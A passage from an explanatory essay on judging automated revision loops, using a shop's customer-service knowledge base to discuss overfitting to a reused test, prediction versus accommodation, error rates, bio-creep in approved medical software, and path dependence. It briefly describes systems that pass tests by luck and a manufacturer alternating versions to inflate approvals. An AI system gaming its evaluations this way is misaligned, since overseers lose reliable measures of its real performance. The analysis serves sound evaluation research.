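Saboia Moreira and Sweet keep the original 20-of-20 claims in the wiki beside the corrections, so that later readers can learn from the mistake. They contrast this with a similar project that replaces outdated claims. Keeping both is better for an audit, but it is risky in a knowledge base used to answer customers, because a search may return the old claim without the correction. In another of their projects, the old page has a status note pointing to the newer result. The shop would need a stricter safeguard, such as excluding withdrawn entries from the search while keeping them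 in the log.

Ghosh and colleagues' system at Meta separates the record from current use in a similar way. Past incidents can suggest a cause, but only evidence from the current failure can support a finding. When engineers find a recurring gap, the system proposes a change to the stored procedures, and the registry links the proposal to the reviewed cases behind it. The change then has to do well on replays of saved incidents, and the procedure's owner reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the change.

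In over 100 update cycles, the system proposed about 30 new skills. The company reports 20 to 40% higher quality for updated skills, but its comparison is early and doesn't isolate the effect of the updates. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a procedure's registry entry shows who owns it and how people reviewed it, but not that it is correct.

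## Whether data used to shape a revision can also support it

Suppose the shop has two knowledge bases that both score 82 on a 100-question test. An employee wrote one from the manual before the test existed. A revision loop produced the other by scoring 99 proposals on the test's questions. The shop has good reason to trust the employee's score more, because the test had no influence on what she wrote. The loop's 82 might be pure luck, since a loop that started at a true accuracy of 70% would reach about 81.5 on average even if none of its proposals made a real improvement.

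Someone then compares the two files and finds that they match word for word. The shop's program will give the same answers from either file, so the shop can't sensibly expect 82% accuracy from one and 70% from the other. But if the shop should be equally confident in the same text with the same test results, it is unclear why it should ever have cared where the text came from.

Philosophers of science have debated a version of this question since the 1840s. A theory *accommodates* data if its author built it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them even though the author didn't use them. In this sense, a theory can predict something already known. Einstein is usually said to have predicted the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit, because he didn't use it to build general relativity. Philosophers call such data *use-novel*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction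 versus Accommodation* (2018), *predictivists* hold that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them. Their opponents hold that the support depends only on the theory's content and the data.

Friedman (2008) set his readers a similar puzzle. One scientist builds a theory from ten experiments and correctly predicts the next ten, while another builds a theory after seeing all 20. Both theories come from the set of possible theories that fit all 20 results, so they seem equally likely to be true. Friedman asks what is wrong with this argument and hints at *false contagion*, in which one event seems to cause others but actually reveals an existing difference. For example, drivers who have had one accident are more likely to have another, partly because some people drive less carefully than others. Similarly, ten correct predictions suggest that a theory's author is good at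 choosing theories, although they don't improve the theory itself.

This also resolves the case of the two files. The employee's score is an unbiased estimate of her text's accuracy, and once the shop knows that the loop's text is identical, the estimate applies to both. How a text was written is evidence about it, but this evidence matters less as the shop learns about the text in other ways.

### Overfitting as the hidden difference

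Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes a theory. Penny Predictor sees only the first part, proposes a theory, and then predicts the rest accurately. The case for expecting Penny's theory to do better in future has five steps:

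1. Observations contain errors, so even a good theory rarely fits them perfectly.
2. A theory that fits more closely than a good theory should has fitted some of the errors, which makes its predictions worse.
3. Annie could have fitted errors anywhere in the data, but Penny couldn't have fitted errors in data she hadn't used.
4. If Penny had overfitted the first part, her theory would probably have predicted the second part badly, so its success is evidence that she didn't.
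5. Annie's close fit provides no such evidence, because an overfitted theory would also fit closely.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because an overfitted theory can still predict the second part well if the errors it fitted were small. The second step also has exceptions. *What is overfitting* (2021) notes that some models fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

The argument also assumes that nobody can check for overfitting directly. For curves, a check is available. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate the predictive accuracy of a model $M$ with $k$ adjustable numbers:

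$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the curve in the model that fits the data best. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity at ten points, the true relationship is a straight line, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is then minus half the total squared error. On average, two models would give these results:

| Model | k | Squared error, old data | Log-likelihood | Akaike score | Squared error, new data at the same points |
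|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 8 | −4 | −6 | 12 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 4 | −2 | −8 | 16 |

The polynomial fits the old data better and the new data worse. By fitting noise, each adjustable number on average lowers the squared error on the old data by 1 and raises it on new data by 1. The resulting gap is 2 in squared error, or 1 in log-likelihood, so Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each adjustable number.

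Anyone who can see both models should prefer the straight line, no matter who proposed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober agree that knowing who predicted the data and who accommodated it adds nothing when the two scientists propose the same theory or when someone can compare their Akaike scores. But a judge who knows only that Penny predicted data that Annie accommodated can't compare the scores, because the judge doesn't know $k$, the number of adjustable parameters, for either model. For that judge, Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory.

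The shop is usually in the same position as this judge, since nobody can count the adjustable numbers in a page of text. It can't use the text's length instead, because Edit 3 was the shortest version of the returns rule and the only wrong one. *Model Selection*, a chapter that discusses Akaike's criterion, argues that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts.

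### Data that fix a number in a theory

Some philosophers have held that data never support a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with a counterexample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, replacing each one, finds that 600 are black, and concludes that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this conclusion very well, even though it was based on them.

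Howson's example assumes that every draw has the same chance of being black. John Worrall argues that data used to fix a number in a theory support the resulting version only if the underlying theory has independent support. For example, physicists can use the light and dark bands from a two-slit experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands support that wavelength, given that light is a wave, but in Worrall's view they don't also support the claim that light is a wave.

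The shop's telephone entry offers a check on this view. Suppose the five questions about closing time each concern a different weekday, and the possible answers are six, seven, eight and nine o'clock. The proposer assumes that the line closes at the same time every day and uses the test results to choose eight. Did those results also support the assumption that the time is the same every day?

The five days' results did support the assumption that the line closes at the same time every day, because there might have been no single hour that fitted them all. If the assumption is true and the four possible hours are equally likely, the chance of the line closing at eight on all five days is 1/4. If each day's hour varies independently, the chance is $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. The results are therefore 256 times as likely if the assumption is true. Worrall could reply that the first day fixed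 the hour and only the other four tested the assumption, but this also gives a ratio of $4^4 = 256$.

The two accounts differ when data are noisy and every observation helps to estimate the number. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, object that splitting the data can then waste information. They average over all the versions of a theory $L$ instead:

$$\Pr(E \mid L) = \sum_i \Pr(E \mid L_i)\,\Pr(L_i \mid L)$$

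$E$ is the evidence, and each version $L_i$ counts in proportion to how plausible it was before that evidence. The same data can then both set a parameter's value and support one theory over another.

This averaging can also explain why prediction often seems to give a theory more support. Suppose a rival theory predicted from the start that the line closes at eight, and both theories were equally plausible before the test. Afterwards the rival is four times as probable as the first theory, which had divided its probability among four hours. Howson used a similar argument to show that an apparent advantage of prediction can come entirely from the theories' initial plausibility. John Maynard Keynes had called that advantage "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supplies the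 extra support.

### Would a false claim have failed the test?

Deborah Mayo rejects a general ban on using data twice. In her view, a test supports a claim only if it is *severe*, meaning that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. A teacher who reports a class's mean exam score has built that claim from the data, but a false claim about the mean could hardly have fitted the scores. By contrast, in 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning, with later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so finding one didn't severely test whether the experience and the trait were linked.

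The shop's questions test some claims more severely than others. A wrong delivery charge would have caused five wrong answers. The unconditional returns rule would have passed whether or not it was true, because no question covered opened goods.

Whether the data can support a revision also depends on what counts as the test. If a version's true accuracy is 70%, the chance that it scores at least 82 on the shop's test is about 0.5%. But if a loop tries 100 such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 82 is about 36%. The relevant figure for the shop is 36%, because the loop would have reported whichever version scored highest. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently for the exam scores and for the search through infant experiences, though Mayo replies that both definitions express the same idea.

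### What a successful prediction reveals about the builder

Other philosophers connect the value of prediction with the way people choose theories. Peter Lipton worries that people will fudge a theory to make it fit data they already have. Chemists once thought burning substances released something called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight when burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This explained the weight gain but fitted badly with everything else they knew about matter. An outsider could judge how coherent such a theory is, but the people who fudge it are often poor judges of that. Knowing that they had to fit the data therefore gives others a reason for suspicion.

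Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. When a theory fits data that the theorist wasn't trying to fit, this suggests that the theorist's aim is good, meaning that their methods lead to the truth. Fitting data they set out to fit doesn't show this. White thinks data the theorist wasn't trying to fit keep this advantage even for someone with all the relevant evidence, because nobody can fully see how reliable a scientist's methods are.

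In an example by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$. Even if only one person in a billion had a reliable method, the second person would almost certainly be one of them.

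Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people then nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue. This fits the case of the identical files, since the history matters less when people can judge the content themselves.

Eric Barnes argues that the relevant history is the evidence that led someone to endorse a claim, not how they thought of it. Suppose a failed question leads a proposer to reread page 12, and the proposer endorses a new wording solely because the page supports it. On Barnes's view, a later success on that question could count as a prediction. The shop could use that success to judge the wording, but the gain in score would still be partly luck, because the failure determined which entry the proposer revised.

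Putting the theory first also carries a risk, because someone may adjust the data to suit it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are therefore less likely than predicted data to be manipulated or fabricated, other things being equal. The employee who wrote the first knowledge base could then have written a test she knew it would pass. Writing the knowledge base before the test protects the score only if she had no say in the questions or the answer key.

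### Does the number of looks at the data matter?

A more general objection to using history rests on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that data bear on competing hypotheses only through the probability each hypothesis gives to the observed results. Results that might have occurred but did not, and the tester's plans, make no difference.

Suppose a candidate and the current version disagree on 12 questions, of which the candidate wins nine and loses three. One tester had planned to stop after 12 disagreements, and another had planned to stop at the third loss. In an ordinary significance test, the probability of a result at least this good by chance is 7.3% for the first tester and 3.3% for the second. Only the second tester's result is significant at the 5% level, although both testers saw the same wins and losses.

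Someone who compares likelihoods gets one answer for both. The results are 4.8 times as likely if the candidate wins 75% of disagreements as if it wins 50%:

$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.5}\right)^9 \left(\frac{0.25}{0.5}\right)^3 \approx 4.8$$

This is also PACE's wealth after these 12 bets, with half staked each time. The objection is right about this case, because how many times the results are checked doesn't change how strongly they favour one fixed hypothesis over another.

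The number of candidates can also be irrelevant if someone states beforehand how plausible different accuracies are. Suppose candidates' true accuracies vary independently around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The formula for regressional Goodhart then gives a candidate that scores 82% an expected true accuracy of about 72%. This estimate is the same whether the candidate was the only one or the best of 100, because the discount applied to a high score depends only on the two standard deviations and the 70% average.

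The number of versions tested matters again when the shop doesn't know how good the proposer is. Suppose all versions have the same accuracy, but the shop can't tell whether it is 70% or 80%. If a single version is tested and scores 82, the odds of 80% over 70% rise by a factor of about 38. If 82 is the best of 100 independent scores, it strongly favours 70%, since the expected best score would be 81.5 at 70% accuracy and about 90 at 80%. This doesn't violate the likelihood principle, because the 99 lower scores are also data, and omitting them from a report hides relevant evidence.

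Someone may also form a hypothesis after seeing the data and then mistake its plausibility given that data for its prior probability. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an expensive earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and decides that a rich visitor is the most likely killer. The detective can't then count the earring and hair again to become more confident. If the evidence favours the visitor by 10 to 1, using it twice would turn this into 100 to 1. A proposer can make the same mistake if it writes an entry because of a failed question, judges the entry plausible because of that failure, and then treats the higher score as new support.

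Bayesian calculations can include as evidence whether someone knew the data before proposing a hypothesis. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, analyse a murder case in which the defendant says the killer was a Samoan man. DNA from the scene has a profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. In their model, a guilty defendant has a 5% chance of telling this story if he didn't know about the DNA report, and is certain to tell it if he did. If the killer was Samoan, the defendant is certain to say so whether or not he knew about the report. His statement therefore favours a Samoan killer over his own guilt by 20 to 1 if he didn't know about the report, and favours neither if he did.

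The shop is in a similar position when it can't judge an entry directly. An entry that fits the test is better evidence that its source is reliable if its author hadn't seen the results. A full list of possible entries and their prior probabilities could replace knowing whether the author had seen them, but nobody has such a list for a knowledge base. The history of the search is a practical substitute, and leaving it out can weaken the support a score provides.

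### Climate models tuned to past temperatures

Climate scientists face the same question when they adjust poorly known quantities in their models to match past observations. A common rule is that those observations can't then count as support for the model. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as Steele and Werndl quote it, says that if a model has been tuned to match an observed quantity, agreement with that quantity "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

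Steele and Werndl think this rule is too simple. One of their examples is a 2002 study by Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann of the past two and a half centuries of warming. It compared models that included only human influences on the climate with models that also included natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to estimate how strongly aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet, and narrowed the likely range from 0–3 watts per square metre to 0–1.5. The versions that best fit the same temperatures all included natural influences. Steele and Werndl think it was proper to use the same data both to estimate the cooling effect and to compare the theories.

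The philosopher Frisch (2014), in *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, rejects both the general ban on using the same data to tune and support a model and the view that tuning is just hypothesis testing. He defends *weak predictivism*, the view that successful predictions sometimes support a model more strongly than a fit to data it was adjusted to match, and he applies this to climate-model tuning. Weak predictivists generally treat successful prediction as a sign that a model has some other virtue, such as not being overfitted.

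Frisch's position is the better guide when nobody has recorded all the choices that shaped a model. In their main example, Steele and Werndl deliberately compare theories with the same number of adjustable quantities, which sets aside the problem that concerns Hitchcock and Sober. They also assume someone can say how plausible each version was before the data came in. They recognise scientists may already have used the temperatures to decide which models to consider. They suggest estimating what one would have believed without that evidence, but admit this can be difficult.

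The extent of tuning is disputed. RealClimate (2016) rejects a claim that scientists had calibrated nearly every model "precisely" to 20th-century records. One set of simulations produced warming of 0.25 to 1.17 °C over the century, far too wide a range for precise tuning to that trend, though this doesn't exclude looser tuning. A paper quoted in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part six tuning and seasonal contrasts* (2017) says that some groups tune to the century's warming, explicitly or implicitly, while others may not. The paper calls for transparent records of development decisions because this difference complicates comparisons of the models' results.

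Keeping some data separate remains useful. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that cross-validation preserves part of the intuition behind the ban. Cross-validation repeatedly fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. It can't help if past temperatures are a poor guide to a much warmer climate, which is another worry Steele and Werndl discuss. For the shop, the corresponding worry is that next year's customers may ask about different things.

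### Do trained models make predictions?

Programmers say that a model "predicts" whenever it produces an output. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask how many correct outputs are predictions in the philosophers' sense. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for individual examples. A correct answer on a new case is therefore still an accommodation rather than a prediction if the case contains only patterns from the training data.

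An image classifier was trained to recognise breast cancer in tissue from one Dutch hospital. On unseen slides from the same hospital, it had a 0.98 probability of rating a random cancerous image as more suspicious than a random healthy one. On slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently, the probability was 0.94. Pizzochero and Ratti classify correct answers on the second hospital's slides as mixed cases, because these images share the signs of cancer with the training data but not its methods of preparation.

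They define a prediction score that measures how far a new case lies from its nearest training examples in the model's internal representation, from 0 (pure accommodation) to 1 (pure prediction). With ten neighbours, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones. They also tested ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, on 300 proteins that had entered a database about five years after its training data, and the median for its correct answers was 0.17. They conclude that most successful outputs are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

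The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the distances come from the model's own representation. A classifier that had learned to ignore staining differences, as a successful model should, would place images from both hospitals close together and so receive a low prediction score. For the protein model, it would help to score a meaningless sequence too, since a representation may place all its inputs fairly close together.

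Answers on unseen images from the first hospital can still be useful evidence, even if they are called accommodations. They show that the model hasn't merely memorised its training images, which was Hitchcock and Sober's concern, but they can't show whether it relies on the hospital's staining. Pizzochero and Ratti reasonably conclude that success under changed conditions is better evidence that the model has learned the signs of cancer.

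### When the history stops mattering

If someone can check an entry's content directly, they don't need to know how it was produced to judge whether it is correct. Page 12 supports Edits 1 and 2 and contradicts Edit 3, regardless of how many wordings the proposer tried. Similarly, the right delivery charge is no less correct because a list of failed questions led the proposer to it. But some entries, such as advice on how long answers should be, have no document to check against.

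For those entries, and for the accuracy of the whole system, the shop needs a fresh test, and the history matters less as the test gets larger. Suppose the shop knows only that the loop produced its file, and on that basis expects a true accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the file then scores 82% on fresh questions, the combined estimate depends on how many there were:

| Fresh questions | Estimated true accuracy |
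|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% |
| 1,000 | 80.3% |
| 10,000 | 81.8% |

With 100 fresh questions, accounting for the loop's history still lowers the estimate by 7.5 points. With 10,000, the estimate barely changes whether a careful employee wrote the file or a loop produced it by luck. These estimates assume that the new questions are typical of what the shop's customers ask and that the grader is right.

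## Why a chain of accepted revisions can fail as a whole

A large fresh test can establish how accurate the shop's program is today, and page 12 can settle whether the returns rule is right. But a manager who looks at a log of 50 accepted edits may want to know whether the whole series was sound. That could mean four different things:

- Each change was reasonable when the shop made it, given the evidence it had.
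- Each change was a real improvement, which means that it raised the true value.
- The final system is better than the first.
- The current content has adequate support now.

If every change was a real improvement, the final system must be better than the first, because the gains add up:

$$V(A_T) - V(A_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(A_t) - V(A_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $A_0$ is the starting system and $A_T$ is the system after $T$ accepted changes. Every term on the right is positive, so the total is too. This assumes that the shop measures value the same way throughout and that customers' questions and their correct answers don't change. Apart from this implication, none of the four claims guarantees another, as some invented histories show.

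| History | Reasonable when made | Every change an improvement | Final beats first | Supported now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop copies a returns rule and a delivery charge from its manual, then changes its returns policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The proposer guesses when the telephone line closes, and the shop later finds a notice confirming it | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One edit drops "unopened" and the next corrects the delivery charge | no | no | yes | no |
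| A rewording that the manual supports passes a strict test by luck but confuses the program | yes | no | no | yes |

In the top row, both entries were correct when the shop added them. The program still does better than its first version, which had neither entry, because it gets the delivery charge right. But it now gives customers the wrong return period.

Current support can also be missing even when nothing outside the knowledge base has changed. If the edit that dropped "unopened" had also corrected the delivery charge, it would have been a real improvement but would still have left a false rule in the knowledge base.

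Chen and colleagues similarly separate three claims about self-improving systems: that the final product is better, that gains accumulate from round to round, and that gains recur when someone reruns the loop. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show accumulation, for example, a developer has to audit every retained version on one fixed set of cases, because an audit of the last version alone could miss a long decline after an early success.

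### The preface paradox in a revision log

Even a log whose entries are all well supported probably contains a mistake. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes the same situation in books. An author believes every statement in her new book, but because readers found errors in her earlier books, she also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief seems rational, but they can't all be true. Makinson's real example is a 1952 mathematics textbook whose preface acknowledges that errors remain.

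Suppose the shop's log contains 20 accepted changes, each with a 95% chance of being a real improvement. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are improvements is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. So the shop has good reason to accept each change, but also to think that at least one is not an improvement. To be 95% confident in all 20, it would need to be about 99.7% confident in each.

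Makinson tentatively answers that a set of beliefs can be irrational even though each belief in it is rational. He accepts the awkward consequence that the author would have to change some of her beliefs to make the set rational. The paradox is also a problem for *Conjunction Closure*, the principle that anyone with justification for believing each of several claims has justification for believing them all together. In a 2022 abstract listed on PhilArchive, Martin Smith observes that philosophers still have familiar ways to defend the principle.

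The shop can avoid the inconsistency by keeping the probabilities, since a 95% chance that each change is correct is consistent with a 36% chance that all of them are. But a knowledge base usually stores plain statements without probabilities. When the program treats every entry as true and combines four independent entries in a reply, each 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all four are correct is only 81%.

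The probability that the whole log is sound depends on whether the changes fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 changes depend on one grader, with a 5% chance of a fault that makes them all bad. The probability that the whole log is sound is then 95%. The expected number of bad changes is one in both cases, but in the second, either none of the changes are bad or all 20 are.

### Any false change, or a small share of them

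Statisticians usually judge a series of tests by one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of accepting at least one false improvement, so a low rate supports the claim that every accepted revision in the log is a real improvement. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of accepted revisions that are false improvements, so a low rate supports only the claim that most of them are real.

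Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are real improvements and 80 are useless. If a test accepts every real improvement and has an independent 5% chance of accepting each useless change, about four of the 24 accepted changes will be useless, or 17%. The chance of accepting at least one useless change is 98%. Reducing the useless share to 10% would require lowering the chance of accepting each useless change to about 2.8%. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the family-wise error rate, would lower it to 0.05% and probably reject many of the real improvements too.

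A low overall share of false changes can hide a group of changes that are often false, just as an evaluator's overall reliability can hide a group of cases it often gets wrong. If a log has 90 correct price updates and ten edits that dropped conditions, five of them wrongly, only 5% of its changes are false, but someone who relies on the edits that dropped conditions will be wrong half the time.

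Mayo-Wilson (2024), in *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, asks what goal either kind of correction serves. He proves that when the payoffs of decisions add up, so that the harm from one mistake doesn't depend on the others, there is always a rule that ignores how many other hypotheses were tested and still has the best possible worst-case average payoff. A person who considers the hypotheses independent can also maximize expected payoff without any adjustment. A wrong delivery charge costs the shop the same whether or not the returns rule is also wrong, so on this argument the number of other edits is no reason to test the charge more strictly.

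The theorem is a good reason not to demand an error-free log by default, but it doesn't fully cover the shop's case. It assumes a separate, independent experiment for each hypothesis, and that assumption fails when 100 edits share one test. Payoffs also interact when a reply draws on several entries or one edit builds on another.

Mayo-Wilson agrees that a result about one hypothesis should affect our confidence in another when the two tend to be true or false together. For instance, evidence that a drug works in 34-year-old women is also evidence that it works in 33-year-old women. If an audit finds that one edit wrongly dropped a condition, the shop should also become less confident in its other edits of that kind.

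### Small losses that pass every test

A shorter knowledge base costs less to run, so the shop might accept any cut that doesn't make the program much less accurate. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is its margin.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and each of ten successive cuts lowers the true accuracy by 1.5 points. Every cut passes because it is compared only with the version before it, but the final version is 15 points less accurate than the original. None of the ten decisions was a statistical error, and all ten cuts would have passed even on a test with a million questions.

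Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug has to be only about as good as the last one that passed. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether bio-creep could also affect software that learns after approval. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's proposal, manufacturers would agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without a new review each time.

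The simulated programs had to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. They were judged on sensitivity, the share of ill patients correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

One simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measures swapped roles each time. A program that started at 80% on both would go to 77.5% and 81.25%, then to 78.75% on both. Each step improves one measure, but after two steps both are lower than at the start. In another simulation, the proposals improved over the first 15 time points, then got worse and better in alternating stretches of ten.

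| Policy | Final specificity / sensitivity, declining proposals | Final specificity / sensitivity, proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 78.2% / 77.7% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

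These are averages over 50 runs. When the quality of proposals declined, comparing each update with the latest version lost about 7 points on both measures. Comparing with the original prevented most of that loss, but it was the worst of the testing policies when quality rose and then fell. After the rise, the program had improved so much that even a much worse update could still beat the original.

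The simulated manufacturer couldn't overfit to a reused test, because the policies evaluated each proposal on patient data collected after the manufacturer submitted it. Using new questions in every round wouldn't stop this kind of decline in the shop's loop either.

Feng and colleagues designed the last two policies in the table to limit errors. aACP-BAC requires each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It tests against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide its error allowance among these comparisons. In the simulations, it limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. The policy can reuse its allowance once the tests that used it leave the window, so it can keep testing, but the limit doesn't cover the whole run.

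aACP-BABR also maintains a series of *benchmarks*, approved versions that have each proved better than the benchmark before. Every new benchmark earns it more error allowance. When each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, this policy averaged 75.7% over the run, compared with 77.0% for comparison with the latest version. The paper's text gives a 4% difference between the final versions under these policies, but its table has both at 80.2%.

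These policies assume that a version that is better now will stay better. In a simulation where the ranking of versions changed over time, aACP-BAC averaged 68.7% on both measures, about 2.4 points worse than never updating. Feng and colleagues concede that neither policy can limit errors indefinitely without approving good changes much more slowly. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

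### Going round in circles

A loop that judges revisions on several measures can keep accepting "improvements" forever without overall progress. Suppose version A has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while version B has 84% and 76%. If a revision is acceptable when it raises one measure and lowers the other by no more than 5 points, each version is an acceptable update to the other. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer could alternate between two such versions to inflate its number of approvals, which is why aACP-BABR's error ratios count benchmarks rather than approvals.

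Removing the margin doesn't solve the problem if the acceptance rule counts how many measures improve. Suppose the shop rates three versions for accuracy, brevity and tone, and keeps a new version if it beats the current one on at least two of these measures.

| Version | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose version B beats version A on brevity and tone, C beats B on accuracy and tone, and A beats C on accuracy and brevity. The loop could accept the changes from A to B, B to C, and C back to A, and end where it began, even if every rating were correct.

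A revision loop can't cycle if each revision must raise a score that combines the measures with fixed weights and is computed on the same cases, or if each revision must improve every measure. But someone has to choose the weights, and requiring every measure to improve will reject most useful trade-offs. Comparing each proposal with all earlier versions, as aACP-BAC does, prevents an exact return to any of them, since no version is better than itself.

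### How one false acceptance changes what follows

A loop's result also depends on the order of its decisions. Suppose the shop's knowledge base is arranged by topic, and the proposer suggests rearranging it by product. Both arrangements are 70% accurate, but the new one scores higher on the test by luck. The proposer then makes 30 edits that suit the new arrangement. Each is a real improvement, and together they raise the program's accuracy to 78%.

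If the shop had kept the arrangement by topic, the same effort would have reached 84%, because most policies apply to all products and one entry per policy could have covered them all. Going back now would undo most of the 30 edits and lower the score, so the acceptance rule rejects it. The false acceptance did no harm by itself, and the final system is better than the first, so neither the log nor an audit of the first and final versions would show the lost 6 points. A false acceptance can also happen to lead to a better result.

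An accepted falsehood can shape later content more directly. For example, the proposer wrote the headphones entry only because it had the unconditional returns rule to build on. After enough such edits, the loop is testing proposals that the proposer would not have made without the mistake, rather than the original knowledge base with one mistake in it.

### The case against demanding a clean history

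A team that cares only about the accuracy of next year's program could reasonably tolerate these false acceptances. A loop that accepts 20 real improvements of 1 point each and five false ones that each lower accuracy by half a point still gains 17.5 points. In the forest-cover experiment by Sun and colleagues, keeping the best scorer led to many false acceptances but about the same final gain as REUSE.

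In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the manufacturer repeatedly retrained the same kind of model on a growing amount of data. Approving every update untested gave an average specificity of 92.8% and sensitivity of 92.2% over the run, compared with 85.8% and 82.5% for aACP-BAC, which tests updates before approving them. The final versions were almost equally good, so testing mainly delayed improvements that would have come anyway.

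That result depends on a proposer whose changes are mostly good. If the proposals keep getting worse, approving all of them leads to a useless program, and a team considering a strict rule usually doesn't know which kind of proposer it has. Still, a clean history has little value in itself when someone audits the final system properly and nobody uses the log for anything else.

If customers complain about wrong answers, the shop may also use the log to go back to an earlier version. It would naturally choose one with a good recorded score, which could be Edit 3. Undoing a single edit is harder still, because later entries may depend on it.

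Another shop that wants to copy a few entries needs evidence for each sentence it copies. Knowing that the original program answers 80% of questions correctly hardly helps it decide whether to trust a particular sentence about returns.

A proposer may also read the log to learn which kinds of edits work. After the three edits to the returns rule, it could conclude that deleting words from policies works. A false acceptance then leaves a bad entry behind and also makes similar proposals more likely.

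Even an accurate log can mislead readers about whether the proposer is improving. Chen and colleagues give an example with two states of a system that score equally. Any proposer gains 0.1 on average when starting from the first state and 0.8 when starting from the second. If an early proposer works on the first state and a later one on the second, the later proposer looks far better, although the two proposers are equally good.

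To tell them apart, a developer has to start both proposers from the same system with the same budget and audit the results. Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improvement procedure, only four made that comparison.

### Checking a chain after the fact

The simplest protection against gradual decline is to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the latest one. With a 2-point margin, the shop would reject the second of the ten cuts, which would put the program 3 points below the older version, if its test was large enough to detect the loss. The older version has to be replaced as the system improves, or it becomes too easy to beat. Feng and colleagues' benchmarks are a sensible way to do this, because a version becomes the new reference only after proving better than the old one.

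Lower bounds on each gain can also show that the final system beats the first. REUSE adds up these bounds, and the total never falls because every accepted change has to be a real improvement. Under a non-inferiority rule, adding up the bounds supports a much weaker conclusion. After ten steps with a 2-point margin, the shop could conclude from the separate tests only that the program has lost no more than 20 points. Comparing the first and final versions directly would be more informative in that case, though neither method checks individual entries.

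To find out which entries help, the shop can remove them one at a time and rerun the test. This works badly when entries overlap. If two entries both contain the right delivery charge, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both would lower the score by 5 points. Many single entries also have effects too small to detect with 100 questions. Evaluator errors distort the results too. With the old answer key, the false wording "within 30 days" would appear to be one of the more valuable parts of the knowledge base.

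The best check for path dependence is to rerun the whole loop from the same starting point. If five runs produce systems with very different accuracy, the original result depended a lot on chance. Few of the studies in the census by Chen and colleagues made this check. Testing one finished system repeatedly measures only the variation in the test, so it can't replace rerunning the loop. Runs can also agree and still be wrong, since all runs with the same answer key would probably drop the word "unopened".

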